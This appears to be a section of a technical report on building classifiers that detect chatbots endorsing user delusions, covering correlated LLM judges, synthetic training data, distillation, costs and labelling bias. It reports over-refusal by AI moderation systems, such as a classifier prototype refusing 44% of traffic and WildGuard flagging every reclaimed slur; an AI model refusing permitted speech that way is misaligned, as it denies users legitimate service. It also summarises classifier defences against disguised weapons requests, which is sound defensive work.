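|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 63% | 66% | 3.0 |
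| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 71% | 68% | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five small ones | 67% | 71% | 3.1 |

The three strong models came from different companies, yet a vote among them was no better than using one alone. A vote among all eleven models only matched the average of those three. With 300 pairs, differences of three or four points could be due to chance, but there is no sign here that voting adds much to a strong model.

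Some of the measured correlation may come from errors in the reference labels, because when a pair is mislabelled, every judge that gets it right is counted as wrong. On another dataset, where the same three models were right 92% of the time, their errors had a correlation of 0.56. If 4% of the reference labels were wrong and each model independently misjudged another 4% of the pairs, the correlation would still be about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues did test random label errors, but on the ten small judges, which make so many real mistakes that label errors affect the correlation less.

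These judges also all answered the same question, whereas labelling functions are usually based on different questions. Smith and colleagues found that T0++'s mistakes were only weakly correlated across its prompts. However, a smaller GPT-3 model gave strongly correlated answers to similar prompts. A company therefore has to measure the correlation for its own questions and model.

### Correcting for the overlap

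One correction is to find similar prompts before using them. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Structure Learning in Prompted Weak Supervision*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared the embeddings of the prompts, removed the most redundant ones and told the label model which of the others were related. This improved on their rerun of Smith and colleagues' method by 5.9 points on average. Most of the gain came from the task about married couples, where F1 rose from 52.1 to 64.8. But Smith and colleagues originally reported 62.9 on that task, so the gain over the published result is only about two points. Su and colleagues also chose their settings on labelled validation sets of 120 to about 2,800 examples.

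Another correction is to model the overlap directly. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, add a term for every pair of judges:

log-odds = b₀ + Σ_j a_j v_j + Σ_{j<k} b_jk v_j v_k

Here a vote v is 1 for positive and 0 for negative. If two judges often flag the same harmless comments, their b_jk can be negative, so their two positive votes together count for less than the sum of their separate weights. With six models judging whether online comments were toxic, this method was right 79% of the time, compared with 72% for a weighted vote that assumed independence and 69% for a simple majority.

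The researchers sampled equal numbers of comments from four bands of toxicity, so about half were positive. The method learned from 3,000 unlabelled comments. At a base rate of 0.1%, 3,000 messages would contain about three positives, and the model would have to estimate 21 numbers from them, one for each judge and one for each of the 15 pairs of judges. The seven-point gain is therefore weak evidence that the method would work for a rare harm. *CARE* (2026) instead models hidden features that mislead all the judges at once, such as the length of a reply. For delusions, a warm tone might mislead them all.

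Hossain and colleagues tried a more modest correction. They left each majority verdict unchanged, ranked the examples by how independent the supporting judges were, and kept only the top-ranked ones. On eight factuality datasets, neither of their two filters beat ranking by plain majority. The filters never change a verdict, so this does not contradict the toxicity result, but it shows that allowing for correlation between judges does not always improve the labels.

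### One strong model or many rules

Some evidence supports combining models. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, describes 2025 work by Horych in which classifiers trained on the combined labels of several models matched classifiers trained on human labels and beat the individual models on several measures. Each model judged the whole task rather than relying on the narrow questions and keywords of classic weak supervision.

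For endorsed delusions, the company should probably start with one strong model and the full policy, and add only rules that use information the model lacks, such as a complaint from a relative or a message three weeks later in which the user writes that none of it was true. Such signals are rare, but they would add much more than ten rewordings of the same prompt, because their errors are less likely to match those of a model reading the original reply.

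The company can check a pair of signals by having people label about 100 messages that both flag. If each signal has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, their mistakes are unrelated, and the harm is as common as the company assumed, about 89 of those messages should be positive. If people find only 45, either the signals share mistakes or the harm is rarer than assumed. In both cases, the label model's probabilities are too high to train on.

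## Can a model write and label the training data?

A company that has a strong model and a full policy can run that model on every message, or use it once to build a training set for a smaller and cheaper classifier. The strong model can help build the set in three ways, and people check something different in each.

| What the model does | What people supply | What people usually check |
|---|---|---|
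| Labels real messages (model-assisted labelling) | The policy and a pool of messages | Samples of the labels, above all where labellers disagree |
| Writes examples from the policy (synthetic data) | Lists of forbidden and permitted content | The classifier's mistakes on real traffic |
| Writes variants of real examples | A few labelled examples | The label of each original, seldom the variants |

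All three have produced useful classifiers with few human judgments of individual examples. These classifiers most often fail by flagging harmless real text that is unlike the generated examples.

### Labelling real messages

In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) of Cisco built a detector for 12 kinds of personal identifier, such as passport and credit card numbers. Plenty of labelled data already existed, but its makers had followed different rules. For instance, they might disagree on whether to label the last four digits of a card number. Hsu and Berlin wrote one definition per identifier and had GPT-5 Mini relabel 1.12 million examples from 77 public datasets. They read samples of the output and revised the definitions whenever they found a recurring error.

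The new labels often contradicted the old ones. For five identifiers in one dataset, GPT-5 Mini removed 59–86% of the positives, mostly because nothing in the text indicated what the number was. Hsu and Berlin sampled 50 of these removals per identifier and asked two stronger models to judge them. GPT-5.6-Sol agreed with the new labels 68% of the time and Claude Opus 5 72% of the time. The relabelling therefore improved the labels on balance, but more than a quarter of the disputed ones remained doubtful.

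Delusions are harder to label than card numbers, and because they are rare, false positives can easily outnumber true ones. At the 8% precision in the earlier example, more than nine in ten of the "positives" that a prompted model adds to the training set would be wrong. If the model labels 50,000 random messages, it flags about 545, and a person rereading one a minute can correct those labels in about nine hours. The model also misses about five positives, which stay among nearly 50,000 negatives and probably do little damage to training. Human checking should therefore go mostly to the flagged messages.

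### Writing examples from the policy

If the company has no real examples, a model can write them. The best-known system of this kind comes from Anthropic, where Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained classifiers to block help with chemical weapons, including when users disguise their requests. The pipeline runs as follows:

1. The team writes a list of forbidden content and a list of permitted content. The permitted list includes school chemistry and common medicines, as well as harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, which are outside this classifier's task.
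2. A model that Anthropic has not trained to refuse writes queries for each entry, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. Another model removes any refusals, which would otherwise enter the data as "harmful" answers.
4. The team multiplies the examples by translating them, rewording them and disguising them in ways that attackers are known to use.
5. It adds a pool of ordinary harmless text, collected from contractors.
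6. It fine-tunes one model to classify what the user types, and another to score the chatbot's answer token by token, so that the system can stop a reply partway.

Nobody has to label the synthetic examples one by one, because each example gets its label from the list the model was writing for. The team still used real conversations from WildChat to help set the thresholds.

An early prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. The team then expanded the permitted list, reset the thresholds and switched to a smaller model. In automated tests, the new version blocked 95% of disguised requests, compared with 14% for the chatbot without classifiers. It increased the compute needed to run the chatbot by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That increase is small for a system that blocks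 messages, but a delusion detector with a false-positive rate of 0.38% and a recall of 95% would have a precision of only 20% at a base rate of 0.1%.

Adding the examples written from the permitted list improved detection by more than 40% at a fixed rate of false alarms, even though the training data already contained the pool of ordinary harmless text. For delusions, the permitted list would start from the policy's exclusions: fiction, astrology, sympathy, and replies that dispute the user's claim. Positives may be harder to generate. Developers have trained recent chatbots to avoid endorsing delusions, so a commercial model may write weak endorsements that are easier to spot than real ones.

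### A harmless twin for each harm

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the company Astroware AI and the Karunya Institute in India, applies the same idea to a much wider range of harms and releases its models openly. Its policy has 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful one, a model writes a harmless counterpart that keeps the topic and alarming vocabulary but changes the purpose, for example to history, journalism or clinical work. These pairs have the same function as the matched replies suggested earlier for a few-shot prompt.

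The finished set has 1.26 million examples. About 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harm, and 17% are ordinary requests. The developers kept each harmful example, its harmless counterpart and all their translations in the same part of the data, because splitting a pair between training and testing would have made the test partly a measure of whether the model recognised the topic.

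On seven public benchmarks, the 0.8-billion-parameter model averaged an F1 of 90.9 and the 4-billion-parameter model about 92. The best competing open model, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 87. Part of this lead may come from familiarity with the benchmarks, because the developers made the synthetic text realistic by modelling it on real prompts, some of them from the training portions of four of the seven benchmarks. The larger model's biggest leads, of 8.9 and 7.3 points, were on two of those four. Familiarity does not explain the whole lead, because the larger model also led by 6.4 points on OpenAI's moderation set, which is not among the listed sources.

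The false-positive rates are much less impressive on a further benchmark, PolyGuardPrompts, which covers 17 languages.

| Test | 0.8B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Seven benchmarks, average | 4.3% | 3.5% or 4.7% |
| PolyGuardPrompts, English | 22.1% | 16.1% |
| European languages | 16.2% | 12.7% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 17.6% |
| Indic languages | 68.5% | 60.7% |
| Southeast Asian languages | 62.7% | 52.6% |

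The paper gives two figures for the larger model on the seven benchmarks. The last two rows probably cover one language each, because Hindi and Thai are the only members of those groups in the benchmark and the reported averages fit. The smaller model missed 0.3% of the harmful English prompts, compared with 9.5% on the seven benchmarks. It flagged the English prompts much more readily, so at least part of the problem is that the threshold did not carry over.

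### Multiplying a few real examples

The company could also start with the few real cases it has. In an early attempt, *Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Balashankar, Ma and colleagues (2023) took five examples of a new rule, retrieved the 100 most similar examples from older rules, and used all 105 for prompt tuning. For threats in Wikipedia comments, AUROC rose from 0.76 with the five examples alone to 0.91 with all 105. A later system would write similar examples instead of retrieving them.

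Borrowing similar examples was essential. On a second task, about moral judgments, borrowing 100 random examples gave no clear improvement. The method also depends on having many labels for related harms, and the "new" rules in this test overlapped with the old ones. For instance, comments labelled obscene were often labelled toxic too. A company whose earlier classifiers cover harassment and self-harm may have few useful examples to borrow for a classifier that detects delusions.

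*Active Learning for Robust and Representative LLM Generation in Safety-Critical Scenarios* (Hassan, Sicilia and Alikhani, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to write extra training examples for a classifier that sorts Reddit posts into six categories, including self-harm, legal advice and emergencies. In each of five rounds, the researchers grouped the unlabelled posts into clusters and picked the posts in each cluster for which the current classifier's predictions were least certain. People labelled 20 posts a round, and GPT-3.5 wrote five variants of each.

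The best classifier had a macro F1 of 64.3 without the variants and 71.5 with them. When the team chose the posts at random and generated variants in the same way, the best score was 66.0. Part of the difference may come from the rarest category, emergencies, which counts as much as any other in macro F1. The team found two emergency posts with random selection and five with the clustered method.

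Each variant kept the human label of its original post, but some had changed in meaning so that the label no longer fit. The emergency category covers non-medical emergencies, and one post in it asked where to get antidotes to nerve agents. GPT-3.5 turned this into a question about getting an EpiPen for severe allergies, which belongs under medical advice. Such an error is a minor problem with six categories, but under a rule as fine as the one about the screenplay heroine, a small rewording could reverse the correct label, so somebody should read the variants too. The count of 100 human labels leaves out 150 for the starting set, 150 for development and 2,700 for testing.

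### Differences from real traffic

*HaloGuard 1.0* points out that generated prompts tend to be grammatical, explicit and uniform in style. If the positives are synthetic and the negatives come from real traffic, a classifier can do well in training by detecting the style. *HaloGuard 1.0* therefore gives the generator a real prompt to imitate in length and tone, and uses that style for both halves of a pair.

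One-sided data can create other shortcuts. An early version of their model was trained on translations of the harmful examples but not of the harmless ones, so it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The company could make the same mistake by having a model write delusional conversations that are all long and emotional, then using short requests for recipes as the harmless examples.

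A generator also keeps producing the most typical cases unless the instructions prevent it. If asked for examples of a chatbot endorsing a delusion, a model might write a hundred conversations with users who believe they are the messiah and none about a failed engine test. Detailed subcategories help, as does varying the form of the conversation within each one. Sharma and colleagues found that using more kinds of augmentation generally improved their classifiers.

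Even a carefully built training set can miss what is unusual about a particular group of users. Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from one standard exam set and 26% from a much harder one. On real chats about chemistry, they blocked an extra 3.4%, about nine times the increase on general traffic. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes, so part of the problem is that smaller ones handle difficult material poorly. For the delusion detector, the equivalent group might be physicists, novelists or members of small religions, and an average over all traffic would hide how often they are wrongly flagged.

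Generating more examples near the boundary between harmless and harmful does not always help. Anthropic did not train its later classifiers on one batch of automatically generated data because the supposedly harmless examples were too close to the forbidden categories, which made the labels noisy.

A few real labels can correct some of this. The probes for high-stakes conversations, trained on synthetic text, improved with 32 labelled examples from the source they were tested on. Hsu and Berlin cite a similar result for personal identifiers, in which an ordinary fine-tuned model needed only 100 to 1,000 labelled examples, depending on the domain, to outperform OpenAI's detector used without any. Neither result shows how many real labels a delusion detector would need, but both suggest that the first hundred are worth paying for even when synthetic data are plentiful. The model's false alarms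 on real traffic are a good source of examples to label.

### Training a small model on a large one's verdicts

In distillation, a small model, the student, learns to reproduce the verdicts of a larger one, the teacher. The student can learn from the teacher's yes-or-no verdict or from its probability, known as a soft label. If the teacher's probability of a violation is p and the student's is q, training reduces

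loss = −[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)]

which is lowest when q equals p. A message that the teacher scores at 0.6 then stays a doubtful case, whereas a yes-or-no label would make it look as certain as a message scored at 0.99. The benefit isn't guaranteed. Anthropic researchers Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained a probe on soft labels from a large classifier and found that the original yes-or-no labels from the synthetic data worked about as well.

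The student can also learn the teacher's reasons. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Toxic Content Detection by Bootstrapping and Distilling Large Language Models*, trained students to write both a verdict and an explanation. Where they had true labels, they used this loss:

loss = Σ_i [CE(s_i, y_i) + λ × c_i × CE(e_i, r_i)]

CE is cross-entropy, the same kind of loss as above. For training example i, s_i is the student's verdict, y_i the true label, e_i the student's explanation and r_i the teacher's. c_i is 1 if the teacher's verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong, so the student learns only from explanations of correct verdicts. λ sets the weight given to the explanations. The students were more than 60 times smaller than typical large models of the time and up to 16.9% more accurate than the baselines.

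Without true labels, the student copies the teacher's mistakes, and a test labelled by the same source won't reveal them. A detector from NVIDIA was trained on a dataset whose labels omitted internet (IP) addresses inside web links. It found 99.5% of IP addresses under the dataset's own labels, but 72% when Hsu and Berlin added the omitted ones. Similarly, if the teacher treats every reply inside a story as fiction, the student will miss the answer about the screenplay heroine, and a test set labelled by the teacher will count the miss as correct.

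### What it costs to read every message

Suppose the company has a million chatbot messages a day. The policy is 2,000 tokens long, a message with its context is 500, and the verdict with brief reasoning is 100. According to Adi (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026*, a guide from a software vendor, Claude Opus 5 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens in August 2026. Input that the system has stored from an earlier request, such as the policy, cost $0.50 per million. One message then costs

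(2,000 × $0.50 + 500 × $5 + 100 × $25) / 1,000,000 = $0.006

or $6,000 a day for all of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a smaller model priced at $1 and $5 per million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*. Anthropic's *Claude 4.5 Haiku* puts the saving on stored input at up to 90%, which brings the cost to $1,200 a day.

The alternative is to have Opus 5 label 50,000 messages once. This costs $375 at the half-price rate for jobs that can wait, without storing the policy. Having experts check 1,000 of the labels, at one a minute and $100 an hour, adds about $1,700. Hsu and Berlin trained their 141-million-parameter student in 25 minutes on four graphics processors (GPUs), so training costs almost nothing. The student handles about 60 inputs a second on one GPU, or five million a day. Assuming the GPU rents for $2 an hour, running the student costs $48 a day.

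| Arrangement | Starting cost | Cost per day | First year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 reads everything | none | $6,000 | $2.2 million |
| Haiku 4.5 reads everything | none | $1,200 | $440,000 |
| Small model reads everything | $2,000 | $48 | $20,000 |
| Small model passes 5.5% to Opus 5 | $2,000 | $378 | $140,000 |

The ranking depends on message volume. Below about 8,000 messages a day, Opus 5 would cost less than a GPU that runs around the clock, so a small company has little reason to distil. Longer reasoning also raises the cost. Adi notes that Opus 5 thinks before answering by default and that customers pay for those tokens as output. With 500 output tokens per message instead of 100, the daily bill for Opus 5 would rise to $16,000.

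The example favours the small model in two ways. First, personal identifiers often have a recognisable format, while judging a delusion takes some knowledge of the world, so the company might need a student with a few billion parameters and more hardware to run it. Second, 50,000 random messages would contain only about 50 positives. To find more, Haiku 4.5 could read one day's traffic for $1,200 and pass the messages it flagged to Opus 5. At the error rates in the earlier example, Haiku 4.5 would flag about 10,900 messages, 900 of them positive, and Opus 5 could read them for about $65. The training set would still cost less than running Opus 5 on all traffic for one day.

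### A fast filter before a slow reader

The last row of the table combines the two models. If the first stage costs c₁ per message and passes on a share f to a second stage that costs c₂, then

cost per message = c₁ + f × c₂

A message must pass both stages to be flagged, so their recalls multiply. A filter that catches 95% of positives, followed by a model that catches 90% of those, gives a recall of 85.5%. The filter's threshold should therefore be low, since the second stage can correct false alarms but never receives the messages the filter missed.

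OpenAI works this way for biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers with high recall pick out content on either subject, and Safety Reasoner, the company's internal policy-reading model, then judges it in detail. In some cases Safety Reasoner runs in the background so users don't have to wait. Even with this filtering, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches, because OpenAI often launches a new model with strict policies and heavy checking, then adjusts the policies as it learns the real risks.

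Anthropic reduced the compute much further by using a probe as the filter. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the final score is a weighted average of the two scores. An earlier version used a small language model as the filter, which accounted for 77% of the system's compute and passed about 10% of traffic to the second stage. With the probe, the whole system needed 3.5% of the compute of the previous generation.

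In a month-long trial that did not affect users, the new system would have refused 0.05% of traffic. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% reported a year earlier, but their rebuilt version of the older design refused 0.073%. Most of the drop in the refusal rate therefore came from changes other than the probe, perhaps from stricter thresholds.

A student trained on the large model's labels is risky to use as a filter for that model, because both may miss the same kinds of delusion. The company can look for positives that only the student misses by sending 1,000 random messages a day straight to the large model, which costs $6. In a month, these would include about 30 positives. The large model might flag 27 of them, along with about 300 false alarms for a person to read. If the filter would have screened out ten of the 27, its threshold is too high or its training set lacks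 examples of some kind of delusion. This check would still miss positives that neither model detects.

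## What biases does each approach bring in?

Bias here means error that systematically affects some groups, dialects, topics or viewpoints. Random error can affect anyone, and collecting more labels reduces it. A large model and a small one trained on its labels can both miss the same kinds of delusion. If one of those kinds is common among members of one church, the models will keep missing it in the same people.

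Collecting more labels per message and taking the majority vote can make bias worse. Suppose a harmless message is in a dialect that only 20% of labellers know well. Those labellers read it correctly, and the rest mistake it for abuse. A majority of three randomly chosen labellers is right about 10% of the time, and a majority of eleven about 1% of the time.

How closely annotators agree is not a reliable sign of bias either. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) describes some annotators who often disagreed but whose errors balanced out. Others agreed closely, with a kappa above 0.75, but were strongly biased in one direction when they judged hate against particular groups.

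### Labels from people

The best-known evidence concerns African American English. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on two widely used collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled. Among tweets that the crowdworkers had not labelled offensive, the first classifier flagged 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. For the second classifier, which looked for abuse, the corresponding figures were 26.0% and 4.5%. Among tweets that the crowdworkers had labelled abusive, hateful or spam, the second classifier missed 30.5% of those in white-aligned English and 4.2% of those in African American English.

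These errors are measured against the crowd's own labels, so the classifiers exaggerated whatever bias the crowd had. However, a program inferred each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary, so the comparison may overrepresent tweets with the most distinctive words. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found bias in the same direction in all five datasets it tested.

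Some bias comes from what annotators know about a message. When Sap and colleagues told annotators a tweet's likely dialect and asked them to treat it as a clue to the writer's race, the average rating of whether a tweet could offend anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiment had no independent standard of what was offensive, and some annotators may have given lower ratings just to avoid seeming prejudiced.

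Annotators' ratings also vary with their beliefs. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, had 641 people rate 15 posts and answer questions about their views. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51, so the score accounts for about a quarter of the variation between annotators. More conservative annotators also tended to rate African American English as more toxic. A second study, with 571 posts and 173 annotators, found associations in the same direction.

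*Personas with Attitudes* (2024) found a similar pattern in language models used as annotators. Models given Black personas rated African American English as less toxic, and openly racist posts as more toxic, than models given conservative personas did.

### Prompted models

Replacing people with a prompted model does not remove the dialect bias. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the same messages in standard American English and in African American English. Eighteen of the models labelled the African American English versions toxic more often, and the average increase across all 19 was 9.1 percentage points. All 19 labelled those versions angry more often, by an average of 15.3 points.

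Changing only a person's name had much smaller effects. The models rated texts with names associated with Black people aggressive 1.2 points more often, and the difference was statistically significant in only one model. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the biases that are easiest to notice, and dialect is harder to audit than a name. The size of the dialect gap in real messages is uncertain because the test used only 20 pairs of messages, which Törnberg made by applying a list of grammatical features.

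A written policy might help, since it can state that a dialect or an in-group expression is not a violation. The most direct test is *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, November 2026), an audit covering reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection. The audit used 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs. At least five annotators from the relevant community judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. Chance and Chang then tested four general models, four moderation systems and Perspective API, an older toxicity classifier.

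The systems agreed poorly with the community's majority verdict, with kappas between −0.10 and 0.30. Agreement was worst for the n-word, where nearly every system did worse than chance and the highest kappa was 0.04. A system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right for about 59% of the posts. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model beat that, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt. WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

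The audit's test is somewhat unfair to the systems. The annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the community, but the published description of the models' task does not include that assumption. WildGuard's developers built it to judge requests to chatbots, but the audit used free-standing posts. Most of the models were also well behind the best available in November 2026. Even so, a platform that used WildGuard on such posts would block all the reclaimed speech in this sample.

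Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use raised F1 by 0.11 to 0.27 for four systems but lowered it for Llama 3 and WildChat. ShieldGemma, a Google model that reads a policy, improved from an F1 of 0.45 to 0.64 after the researchers added a sentence exempting reclaimed language. Its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the two groups moved slightly apart, although Chance and Chang attribute the improvement to a uniform drop in scores. The model also became more likely to miss real abuse.

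A post seldom states who wrote it, and a better definition cannot supply that information. The delusion detector will have the same problem with a sentence such as "my grandmother visited me last night". In some communities this is an ordinary way to talk about a dream or mourning, but from another user it could be an early sign of psychosis.

Prompted models also treat topics unevenly. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) used content that its authors thought needed little or no moderation. GPT-5 refused most often on abortion, while OpenAI's moderation endpoint most often flagged subjects politically sensitive in China.

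### Samples that follow the first model

Active learning adds bias through its choice of which examples people label. In the hate speech experiment described earlier, a classifier that started with abuse of Muslims almost never found abuse of other religions. In *D-CALM*, Hassan and Alikhani (2023) call such a classifier "confidently wrong". They tested uncertainty sampling on a set of hateful messages labelled according to the group attacked. In one round it picked, on average, more than 25 messages about Jews and fewer than five about people of colour.

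D-CALM, their alternative, directs labels to the areas where the classifier makes most mistakes:

1. The system groups the unlabelled pool into clusters, and assigns a separate set of labelled examples to the same clusters.
2. It measures the classifier's accuracy, A_i, on the labelled examples in each cluster i.
3. It divides the next batch of N labels in proportion to the error rates:

   labels for cluster i = N × (1 − A_i) / Σ_j (1 − A_j)

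4. It splits each cluster into as many smaller clusters as it has labels to spend there, and people label the most uncertain message in each.

If two clusters have accuracies of 90% and 60%, a batch of 50 labels is divided in proportion to their error rates, so the first cluster gets 10 and the second gets 40. A company that worries more about missed positives than false alarms can use the share of positives missed instead of the error rate.

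D-CALM selected twice as many messages about people of colour as uncertainty sampling, but still fewer than ten. Using BERT as the classifier, it scored higher than uncertainty sampling in 32 of 40 comparisons across eight datasets and five label budgets. It scored higher than random sampling in 33 of the 40, and by more than five points of macro F1 in 15 of those.

The budgets of 100 to 300 labels exclude the separate labelled set of 500 to about 2,400 examples. A company with 50 positives would have about five in each of ten clusters, too few to show where the classifier fails. In the hate speech test, the label was the group under attack, so the result shows that D-CALM finds rare classes. It is weaker evidence that D-CALM would protect a group that the labels don't identify.

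### Keywords and invented examples

Weak supervision can build prejudice directly into a classifier, because words that name a group are common in abuse of that group. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested a keyword list on posts written to resemble hate without being hateful, such as replies that quote abuse to condemn it. In English, the list flagged 52.7% of these harmless posts and missed 60.7% of hateful posts that contained no slurs or swearing. Its performance on the two sets together was worse than random guessing.

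The word list caught hate largely through words such as "gay" and "black", which also caused many of the false alarms. A longer list cut the misses to 45.7% but raised the false alarms to 70.2%. Rules that detect delusions by looking for "God told me" or "the spirits" would have the same weakness.

Synthetic data reproduce the tendencies of the model that generates them. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) addresses one of these, the tendency to turn African American English into standard English. If the generator does this, the classifier may get no examples of other dialects until it runs on real traffic. Generators may also use African American English more often when asked to write toxic examples, since models associate it with anger and toxicity when they label text. The effect on generation is an inference, because Törnberg's experiments covered only labelling.

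Reading a sample of the data is an unreliable way to check for stereotypes. In *Data Caricatures* (2025), annotators who judged texts in African American English agreed well on whether the dialect was present (kappa 0.75). They agreed no more than chance would predict on whether a text reinforced a stereotype (kappa −0.02), although each pair of annotators shared only about 14 texts. Counting the names, religions, nationalities and dialects in the positive and negative examples would be more reliable. The counts would show, for example, whether most of the invented characters who believe they are being persecuted are immigrants.

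### Why small sets concentrate bias

With 100,000 labels from hundreds of crowdworkers, one person's unusual views have little effect, but views that most of them share still matter. When there are only 80 labels, one or two authors may determine the classifier's whole decision boundary. The draft policy for delusions exempts "common religious beliefs", and its author has to decide which beliefs are common. An author who knows only Christianity might label a vision of the Virgin Mary as exempt and a message from an ancestor as delusional, with no other labels to offset that choice.

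Small training sets also introduce bias by chance. Suppose a set has 40 positives and 40 negatives, and eight of the 80 messages mention a hospital, which is irrelevant to the harm. The chance that at least seven of those eight are positives is about 3%, so among 100 irrelevant features of this kind, about three would look like strong signs of the harm. The coincidence is random error, but a classifier that learns it repeats the error for every user who mentions a hospital. With 800 examples, such a lopsided split would almost never happen by chance.

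Mozes and colleagues, in their paper on training with 80 examples, note that fewer people review a policy when one person turns it into a dataset, but that a small set may also be simpler to review and correct. This is an advantage because correcting even five of the 80 labels could noticeably move the classifier's decision boundary. But the person who wrote the dataset is likely to repeat their original judgments when reviewing it, and rereading the examples does not reveal a group that they leave out. Someone with a different background should therefore review the set and look for missing examples.

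### Equally accurate classifiers that disagree

Some unfair treatment comes from chance in training rather than from anyone's views. Two classifiers can have the same overall accuracy and still disagree about particular messages, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* by training the same toxicity classifier many times, changing only the random seed, which sets some of the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They discarded any run that was clearly worse than a published model.

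If m of M classifiers flag a post, the chance that two of them, picked at random, disagree about it is

disagreement = 2m(M − m) / (M(M − 1))

With 5 of 35 classifiers flagging a post, this is about 0.25. The table gives averages over four public test sets.

| Training data | Classifiers compared | Posts with any disagreement | Average disagreement between two classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 35 | 34.2% | 8.3% |
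| Jigsaw | 16 | 23.9% | 6.9% |

The 34.2% counts every post on which at least one classifier disagreed with the others, so it grows with the number of classifiers. On a typical disputed post, about 14% of the classifiers were in the minority. Gomez and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they compare the 34.2% to a judge who decides a third of cases by flipping a coin. The 8.3% is more relevant to a company that trains one classifier, since it estimates how many verdicts would change if the company trained it again. The test sets were also difficult. In three of the four, the published model that served as the standard was right on only 58–68% of posts.

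The classifiers disagreed even about some posts on which human annotators were unanimous. Among the Jigsaw classifiers, racist posts were more than twice as likely to receive conflicting classifications as posts attacking women or men. This extra uncertainty about racist posts is a bias, even though chance decides which of them get through.

Prompted models have a similar problem. The two nearly identical prompts at Spotify had the same accuracy but produced different verdicts, and *Judged in Company* (2026) reports that a verdict can depend on which other items share the prompt. Differences between products are even larger. In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023), about 17.5% of comments were flagged by exactly one of several moderation systems, and only 0.03% were flagged by all of them. Those systems had different training data and definitions, so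 seeds account for only part of the gap.

Voting reduces the random variation between classifiers. If 14% of possible classifiers would give the minority verdict on a message, a single classifier has a 14% chance of giving it, and a majority vote of five has about a 2% chance. The GPU in the earlier cost example could just about run five small models on a million messages a day. Voting doesn't reduce a bias that all five share, and it helps little when classifiers split nearly evenly on a message.

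### Languages with no labels

A company usually collects its first labels in English and may have none in other languages for a new harm. Sabadin and colleagues found uneven results across languages even for hate speech, which researchers have studied for years. They tested five openly available systems in eleven languages, on cases that native speakers had written or checked. The table covers two guard models, Qwen3Guard-8B and PolyGuard. The first figure in each pair is the share of harmless text resembling hate speech that the model flagged, and the second is the share of implicit hate that it missed.

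| Language | Qwen3Guard-8B, flagged / missed | PolyGuard, flagged / missed | AUROC of the two models | Individual native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% / 9% | 61% / 1% | 0.84, 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 31% / 9% | 64% / 4% | 0.81, 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Polish | 31% / 19% | 64% / 3% | 0.77, 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Arabic | 29% / 63% | 69% / 16% | 0.59, 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% / 77% | 57% / 40% | 0.54, 0.54 | 0.92 |

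The last column gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on hateful and harmless cases, which is comparable with AUROC for yes-or-no judgments. In Hindi, both models scored close to chance on cases that native speakers found fairly easy. Qwen3Guard flags so little Hindi text that a company checking only false alarms would conclude it treats Hindi speakers best.

Larger models did not close the gap. In nine of the languages, average AUROC rose from 0.65 with a small version of Qwen3Guard to 0.81 with the 8-billion-parameter one, but Arabic and Hindi barely improved. Developers designed the guard models for chatbot requests, not for hate speech. The study also left out the largest commercial models, which may well do better. Two of the paper's three authors work for a company that sells online safety tools.

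Translating the English training set is unlikely to be enough, because translated conversations tend to be in the formal written language, while many people type Hindi in Latin letters or mix it with English. PolyGuard and *HaloGuard 1.0* both relied substantially on machine translation. PolyGuard did badly in Hindi and Arabic even though its training covered both, and *HaloGuard 1.0* raised many false alarms in Hindi after training on translated pairs.

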